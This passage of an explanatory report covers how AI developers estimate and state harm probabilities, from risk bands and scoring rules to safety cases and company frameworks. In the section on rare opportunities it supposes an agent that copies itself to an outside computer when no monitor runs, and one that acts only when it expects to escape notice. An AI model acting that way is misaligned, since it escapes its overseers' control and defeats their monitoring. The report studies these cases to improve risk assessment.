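Wisakanto and colleagues sacrifice precision to cover more kinds of harm. Their assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and points of contact with the world, and write scenarios for each. They place every scenario in one of six bands of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood, most of which span a factor of ten. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors record their reasons, discuss their disagreements, and keep the highest estimate they haven't ruled out.

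Bands avoid false precision, but they don't remove the uncertainty. If an analyst knows each of four steps only to within a factor of ten, the product can vary by a factor of 10,000. The summary also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios in a group, not their combined risk. If a hundred unrelated scenarios each have a probability of one in 1,000, the probability of at least one of them occurring is nearly 10%, but the summary would show only the band for one in 1,000.

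Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to tell one very low probability from another, and that nobody can properly validate estimates for events that have never happened. They defend making such estimates because doing so makes assumptions explicit enough for others to challenge. The history of nuclear power offers some support for this argument. According to SaferAI's summary, the first probabilistic study of American reactors, in 1975, was heavily criticized, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. Yet the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island, also in 1979, began with seemingly minor events.

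### Harms with and without a frequency

Some harms recur often enough that we can estimate them by counting, and expert opinion adds little to those estimates. For example, a company that refunds customers for a chatbot's mistakes can soon get a good estimate of harm per failure by dividing the number of refunds by the number of mistakes.

The probability of a destructive worm is harder to estimate. Halstead and Righetti count two since 2009 that did at least $1 billion of damage, WannaCry and NotPetya, and put the probability at about 13% a year. If such attacks were independent and equally likely every year, the 95% interval would run from about one attack every 66 years to one every two years. Even that is too narrow, because both attacks came in 2017 and used exploits from the same leak of American government hacking tools, which makes them closer to one event than to two.

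The record is even less informative about the largest losses. A worm that did $100 billion of damage once a century would add $1 billion a year to the expected loss, about as much as the historical average that Halstead and Righetti calculate. But there would be an 85% chance that 16 years would pass without one.

For a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an engineered pandemic created with a model's help, there are no past cases from which to estimate a frequency. By the rule of three, ten years without one would give an upper bound of three per decade, and even that assumes the early years, with weaker models, were as dangerous as the later ones. Multiplying a past rate by the effect of AI doesn't work either, since any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues raise this problem in their cyber report, using the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium processing plant.

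Analysts can still look for evidence about each step. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert estimates and rates from comparable events. Past attacks may show how often people with the necessary skills want to kill on a large scale, and laboratory tests may show how much a model helps them. The resulting probability is a credence based partly on measurement and partly on judgement, and it is at most as reliable as the estimate for the least certain step.

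### Failures that depend on a rare opportunity

An AI agent might do something harmful only when a particular opportunity arises. Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to consider how often each step has the opportunity to occur. For an agent, this means splitting the failure rate:

P(failure in a task) = P(opportunity) × P(failure, given the opportunity)

Suppose an agent would copy itself to an outside computer whenever it had the necessary passwords and no monitor was running, and that these two conditions occur together in one task in 10 million. A test of a million ordinary tasks would have a 90% probability of including no task that meets both conditions. Seeing no failures in that test would therefore provide almost no evidence about what the agent does when both conditions are met.

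The rate could also jump without any change in the model, and extrapolating from past use would not predict it. If the developer gave its agents wider access, the opportunity for the failure, and therefore the failure itself, might become a thousand times as common. A monitoring outage could also give thousands of copies the same opportunity on the same day.

Testers can create the opportunity artificially. If an agent behaves well in 100 independent trials and doesn't recognise them as tests, the upper bound on its probability of failure given the opportunity is about 3%.

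Safeguards also need separate treatment, because a monitor that misses 1% of harmful actions chosen at random could miss nearly all the actions of an agent that acts only when it expects to escape notice. Wisakanto and colleagues regard this as a basic difference between AI systems and most engineered systems, because an AI system may find and exploit weaknesses its designers didn't know about.

### Incidents and near misses

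A well-documented incident proves that a route to harm exists, and a count of incidents gives a minimum number of harms. Turning that count into a probability also requires the number of failures that did no damage, which reports rarely include. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues explain that attackers disclose little, and mostly about their successes, while victims may not detect attacks or may hide them to protect their reputations. It may also be unclear from an incident report whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI.

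Real incidents can also test a risk model. If a model predicts hundreds of conspicuous attacks a year, incidents will soon show whether it is roughly right or badly wrong, but they can't test a prediction of one catastrophe a century in the same way. In its summary, SaferAI says it has not yet compared its models with real incidents, which it calls an essential step.

Near misses, which get past some safeguards but stop short of serious damage, are more common than disasters and can supply probabilities for the earlier steps. Suppose an audit finds 40 attempts that got past a model's refusals, and the account monitor had caught all 40. The upper bound on the monitor's miss rate is then about 7%. This works only if the audit finds attempts without relying on the monitor, because otherwise the attempts the monitor missed would never be counted.

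A near miss can also show how much worse an incident might have been. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage before an accidental "kill switch" in its code stopped it after seven hours, and that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have done about $100 billion. The kill switch is good evidence of how large the damage could have been, but we can't estimate from one case how often attackers will make such a mistake.

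A large incident also changes the conditions that produced it. Defenders may fix the weakness, or other attackers may copy the method. Halstead and Righetti limit their model to the first major worm because the record up to that point may be a poor guide to what follows.

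## How should the final probability be calculated and stated?

A developer has to combine its failure count, forecast of use and estimates of harm into a probability. The order of the arithmetic can affect the result more than any of the measurements.

### One example through the whole chain

Suppose a developer replays 100,000 recent conversations with a new model. A judge flags two failures, and people confirm both by reading the transcripts. The simple failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, but with a Jeffreys prior the estimate is (2 + ½)/(100,000 + 1), or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Williams and colleagues make the same adjustment to their counts so that a kind of failure that never appears in the simulation doesn't get a forecast of zero.

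If real use resembles the replayed conversations, 100 million conversations after release will produce about 2,500 failures. The developer knows much less about what fraction of those failures will lead to serious harm, and considers one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100 equally likely.

| Probability of harm per failure | Credence | Expected harms | Probability of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
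| 10⁻⁶ | 1/3 | 0.0025 | 0.25% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1/3 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 10⁻² | 1/3 | 25 | Practically 100% |

The average of the last column is 41%, and that is the developer's credence that the release will cause at least one serious harm.

Averaging the harm rate per failure first gives 0.34%, which implies 8.4 expected harms and a 99.98% probability of at least one. This overstates the probability, as it did with two possible failure rates, because all 2,500 failures share one unknown harm rate. The expected number of harms is still correct, but 99% of it comes from the third case.

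The failure rate is uncertain too. Two failures in 100,000 give a 95% interval from 0.24 to 7.2 per 100,000, a thirtyfold range. But the final probability falls only from 41% to 40% if we average over the whole posterior for the failure rate instead of using the single value 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

### Which input matters most

The rate in real use may also differ from the rate in the replay. Most of the forecasts by Williams and colleagues were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate, and the worst was 21 times too low. The table changes one input at a time.

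| Change to the example | Probability of at least one harm | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 8.4 |
| Real failure rate 5 times lower | 35% | 1.7 |
| Real failure rate 5 times higher | 58% | 42 |
| Real failure rate 21 times higher | 68% | 177 |
| Harm per failure known to be 10⁻⁶ | 0.25% | 0.0025 |
| Harm per failure known to be 10⁻² | Practically 100% | 25 |

The harm per failure matters most by far. Errors in the failure rate mainly affect the middle case, because harm is nearly certain in the highest case and unlikely in the lowest. A developer who thinks the real failure rate is equally likely to be five times lower, the same or five times higher should put the probability of at least one harm at 44%, only slightly above 41%.

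The developer should therefore spend its next month studying how often failures lead to harm rather than replaying more conversations. If it replayed a million conversations and found 20 failures, the probability of at least one harm would still be about 40%. If it instead traced 300 similar failures by the previous model and found that none had led to harm, its credence in the highest harm rate would fall from 33% to about 2%, and the probability of at least one harm would fall to 13%. This assumes that investigators would have found any harm, and that the new model's failures are no more dangerous than the old one's.

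The ranking changes for a smaller release. With one million conversations, the probability of at least one harm is 7.5%, and a failure rate five times higher would raise it to 24%. Errors in the failure rate matter more here because even the highest harm rate no longer makes harm almost certain.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Every figure so far assumes that the method is sound. A 1% chance of a serious flaw in the calculation would change the 41% by less than one percentage point, but it could change a very small probability by a much larger factor.

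Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁴

That is a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula, where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

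P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X given A), the probability of harm X if the report's argument is sound (A). The overall probability of harm also depends on the chance that the argument is unsound and the chance of harm in that case. In one example, the report calculates one in a billion, and the other two probabilities are each one in a thousand. The overall probability of harm is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

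A sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model based on that theory, and correct calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

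AI forecasts have had calculation errors too. Williams and colleagues registered the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies, but it was 267.7. The mistake made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were, and correcting it raised the p-value of the study's main test from 0.20 to 0.66. The misprinted sign in Jones and colleagues' formula is another example.

To gauge how often serious arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They treat this as a lower limit because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying errors that might not change a conclusion.

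Before an American particle collider began work, physicists calculated that the probability of it creating "strange matter" able to convert the whole planet was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far above the risk the argument was meant to bound. Five years after the collider started, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The physicists had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound was lower, at 10⁻¹² a year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the activity is dangerous.

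Some stated probabilities are far too small for any argument to support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure the physics behind the figure is correct.

### Are the added numbers only guesses?

One objection is that the two 1% figures are guesses, while the one-in-a-million figure at least came from a calculation. If the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw could each be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the total probability of catastrophe could range from two in a million to one in 100.

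That range is a good reason not to report 10⁻⁴ as a finding, but it doesn't justify using the original figure. Leaving out the second term sets it to zero, which is a worse guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that decision-makers cannot avoid rough expert probabilities when they have to choose, since doing nothing is one of the options.

Ord and colleagues say nobody has much idea what P(X given not A) should be for the Large Hadron Collider, so they work backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the second term has to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, P(X given not A) would have to be below 0.15%, and someone would need to argue for a figure that low. An AI developer can do the same. If its risk limit is one in 100,000 and it allows a 1% chance that its analysis is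 flawed, it needs evidence that the risk would be below about 0.1% if the analysis were flawed. The record of earlier models might provide some, because it doesn't depend on the analysis.

Another objection, that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower, is fair for a calculated risk of 30% but weak for one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher.

Their argument could also be mistaken, as they acknowledge. But even if we had a 90% chance of being right to take the report's one in a billion at face value, the probability would still be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

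To reduce the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication, a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, and a red team that tries to demonstrate the risk. A second analysis that uses the same judge and the same replayed conversations would add much less, because both analyses could be wrong for the same reason.

### How to score the forecasts

Once the outcome is known, a *scoring rule* converts a forecast into a penalty. A rule is *proper* if forecasters get the lowest average penalty by stating what they believe. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are proper, but they score forecasts of rare events very differently.

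Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 releases a one-in-a-million probability of causing harm, another gives each a 1% probability, and exactly one release causes harm.

| Total penalty over 100 releases | Forecast of 10⁻⁶ | Forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Log score | 13.8 | 5.6 |

The Brier score hardly separates the two forecasts, because it measures absolute differences and they are less than one percentage point apart. The log score heavily penalises the forecaster who called the event nearly impossible.

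*Log error* is different from the log score. It compares a forecast rate with the true rate and counts the orders of magnitude between them, so being 100 times too high and 100 times too low are equally bad. Williams and colleagues report their errors as factors for a similar reason, since they care most about large proportional mistakes. For their hypothesis tests they used the log score, because factor errors are hard to test statistically. If a forecast is m times the true rate q, and both are small, the log score adds an average penalty of about

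q × (m − 1 − ln m)

The penalty is proportional to q. Doubling the rate of a failure that occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as doubling the rate of one that occurs three times, so a few common failures dominated the main test.

The formula also shows that the log score can penalize underestimates less than overestimates. For a rare failure, the average penalty for a tenfold overestimate is nearly five times that for a tenfold underestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model would usually want underestimates to carry the larger penalty.

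Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that makes this choice explicit. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

loss = integral from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The integral adds up a penalty over all the values between the truth and the estimate. A larger α increases the penalty at values near zero, so it penalises underestimates more. The tiny constant ε keeps the loss finite when an estimate is exactly zero. Multiplying the integral by q^(α−2) gives the same proportional error about the same penalty for any q. Ignoring ε, the penalties for a tenfold error are as follows.

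| α | Equivalent rule | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error, as in the Brier score | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | Log score, for rare events | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | Equal penalties | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | – | 0.4 | 40.5 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for comparing methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing ordinary products and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. For such audits, they also suggest giving extra weight to the rarest events.

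An estimate equal to the true probability q always gets the lowest loss. But when a forecaster is unsure of q, the factor q^(α−2) can give them an incentive to report something other than their average estimate. For example, a forecaster who thinks 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ are equally likely has an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, but they would minimise their expected loss by reporting 10⁻⁵ if α is 1.5, or almost 10⁻⁴ if α is 3. Squared log error also favours 10⁻⁵. A developer that multiplies the reported figure by its number of users needs the average, so it should ask for that and use the loss only to choose between estimation methods.

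Choosing a method this way requires true probabilities, which researchers can measure only for fairly common failures or in small experiments. They can't use a scoring rule to check a one-in-a-million forecast of a catastrophe within a realistic number of releases. Ord and colleagues suggest testing whether the same analysis correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters. For an AI model, the analysis could be tested on failure rates, blocked attempts at misuse and minor harms.

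### What to put in the report

The 41% is useful on its own if the developer has set a limit on the probability of any serious harm, but it can understate how much a safeguard helps. If a new filter blocks 90% of the failures, the expected number of harms falls from 8.4 to 0.84, but the probability of at least one falls only from 41% to 31%, because 250 failures would still make harm likely in the highest case. A developer choosing between releasing now, adding the filter and waiting needs both the expected number of harms and the probability of at least one for each option.

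A distribution also shows where the 41% comes from. If the developer reports one-third credence each in 0.25%, 22% and nearly 100%, readers can see that it doesn't know how dangerous its failures are and that finding out could change the decision. If the model were known to have a 41% probability of causing harm, research into harm per failure wouldn't help, and a different response would be needed.

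An upper bound relies less on judgement. From two failures in 100,000, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 6.3 per 100,000, provided that the judge misses no failures and users keep sending the same mix of queries. This is enough to check a limit on failures, but it does not bound harm because the test does not measure what happens after a failure.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include all of these figures and the reasons for believing them, so that reviewers can challenge individual steps, such as the claim that replayed conversations resemble real ones. Without probabilities, reviewers can miss how small doubts add up. If ten steps are independent and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only 60%. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier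 AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### What regulators and developers ask for

The European Union's most detailed guidance is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its chairs explain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that companies can choose to follow it to meet their legal duties for the most advanced models. Companies that do so have to assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says the earlier steps include forecasting, model evaluations and modelling how a risk might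 lead to harm. The Code accepts estimates in words or numbers, so a company can comply without calculating a figure like the 41%.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the European code and a Californian law. The framework covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. Its approach to the risk of public manipulation is still at an early stage.

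In practice, OpenAI expresses these estimates "where appropriate and practicable" as tiers of capability. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. OpenAI then judges whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, with a safety margin. It may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. Its criteria for accepting a risk don't include a numerical probability. Similarly, under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

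OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out protections for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after public release.

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assess them against 65 criteria from established risk management in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and note that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. An outsider can check a numerical limit more easily than a promise to minimise risk sufficiently. But a company with a strict limit has a reason to choose favourable assumptions. In the worked example, dropping the highest harm rate would cut the reported probability from 41% to 11%.

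One requirement in OpenAI's governance framework would expose such a choice. The company must document why it considers a risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. In the worked example, one condition could be a failure rate above 7 per 100,000 in real use. Another could be a single confirmed harm among the first 300 failures, which would raise the developer's credence in the highest harm rate from 33% to 83%.
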